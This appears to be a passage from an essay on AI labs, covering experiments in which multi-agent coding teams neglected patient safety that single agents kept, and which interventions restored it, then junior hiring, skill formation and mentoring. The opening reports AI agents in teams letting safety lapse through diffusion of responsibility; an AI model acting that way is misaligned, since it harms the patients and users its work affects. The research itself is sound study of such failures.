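| Safety document from the project manager | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead had authority to change any file. Before the manager divided up the work, the safety document set out what the whole system had to achieve. In their abstract, Srinivasan and colleagues call both measures effective, but their detailed results are more mixed. Only the two together reliably brought teams back to the single-agent level on the sepsis task, and for one model they closed only part of the gap on the recommender task. The lead alone gave uneven results on two models. The document alone helped modestly and didn't get agents to check more, so it probably just made each coder more careful with its own part.

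Group chat helped some of the stronger models, but its average gain could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed to close the sepsis gap, which casts doubt on the company claim that safety is everyone's job. Giving one agent both the responsibility and the power to act on it worked better. In Zucker's dark-room experiment, too, a job title had more influence than another person's opinion.

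The experiments have limits. All five models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. Sonnet 4.6 had access to each run's outcome before it checked for lapses, although it had to quote evidence for each lapse. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results much less well. Since no program could meet both goals, "safer" here means a choice that gave more weight to patients and less to the budget.

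The combination of a safety lead and a safety document worked best, and both relied on text that agents read during the task. Each agent had learned some concern for patients in training and showed it when working alone. In a team, the most reliable way to get agents to act on that concern included a written instruction that made one of them responsible.

### What is left for the juniors

The people who used to do this work were often learning from it. Anthropic says its employees commonly start with tasks that somebody else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose their own method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Lave and Wenger's apprentice tailors advanced in much the same way.

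Agents have taken over much of that early work and are moving on to the harder work that used to follow it. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. A new engineer may therefore start by reviewing an agent's work without having done such work unaided. That could still be a good education if an experienced colleague also reviews the work and explains what the new engineer missed.

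Evidence from outside the labs suggests that employment of junior workers is falling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people that age fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen, so AI may explain only part of the fall among developers.

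In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. People who asked the assistant for explanations scored much higher than people who had it write the code.

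This is weak evidence about safety norms at AI labs. The payroll study counts jobs, the experiment tested a technical skill over a short session, and neither measured norms. The labs are also still hiring fast, so their juniors have jobs, though it is much less clear what they learn in them.

### Whether seniors still teach

OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this question in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), though it was measuring something else. According to the report, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved.

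OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, and it is clearly an improvement for somebody with a broken script late at night. But a newcomer who brings a script to a colleague may also hear that nobody should run it on that cluster, or see the colleague stop to check something that looked fine. Collins's laser builders learned about the capacitor on such visits, often without knowing that they needed to.

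An unnamed employee quoted by Anthropic described work as "a gift economy of small favors between humans", in which each request for help created a little debt and "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, the employee wrote, but each favour it replaces is "a lost bid for human collaboration". One employee's regret doesn't show that norms have weakened, though it is consistent with the empty office hours.

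Meanwhile, more people need teaching. OpenAI reports that its researchers' effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company attributed this partly to new hires and staff who moved from other work. Some of these people must be learning what a serious concern looks like while the usual chances to ask a colleague become rarer.

Senior staff still correct mistakes, but many of those mistakes are now made by agents. According to OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first part of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. A surgeon who corrects a resident improves that resident, and others in the room may learn from it, whereas an engineer who corrects an agent usually improves only one session, with no junior watching. To make the correction last, the engineer has to write it down where the next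 agent will read it. Supervising agents therefore gives experienced staff a practical reason to write down what they would once have said in passing, and new colleagues can read those instructions too.
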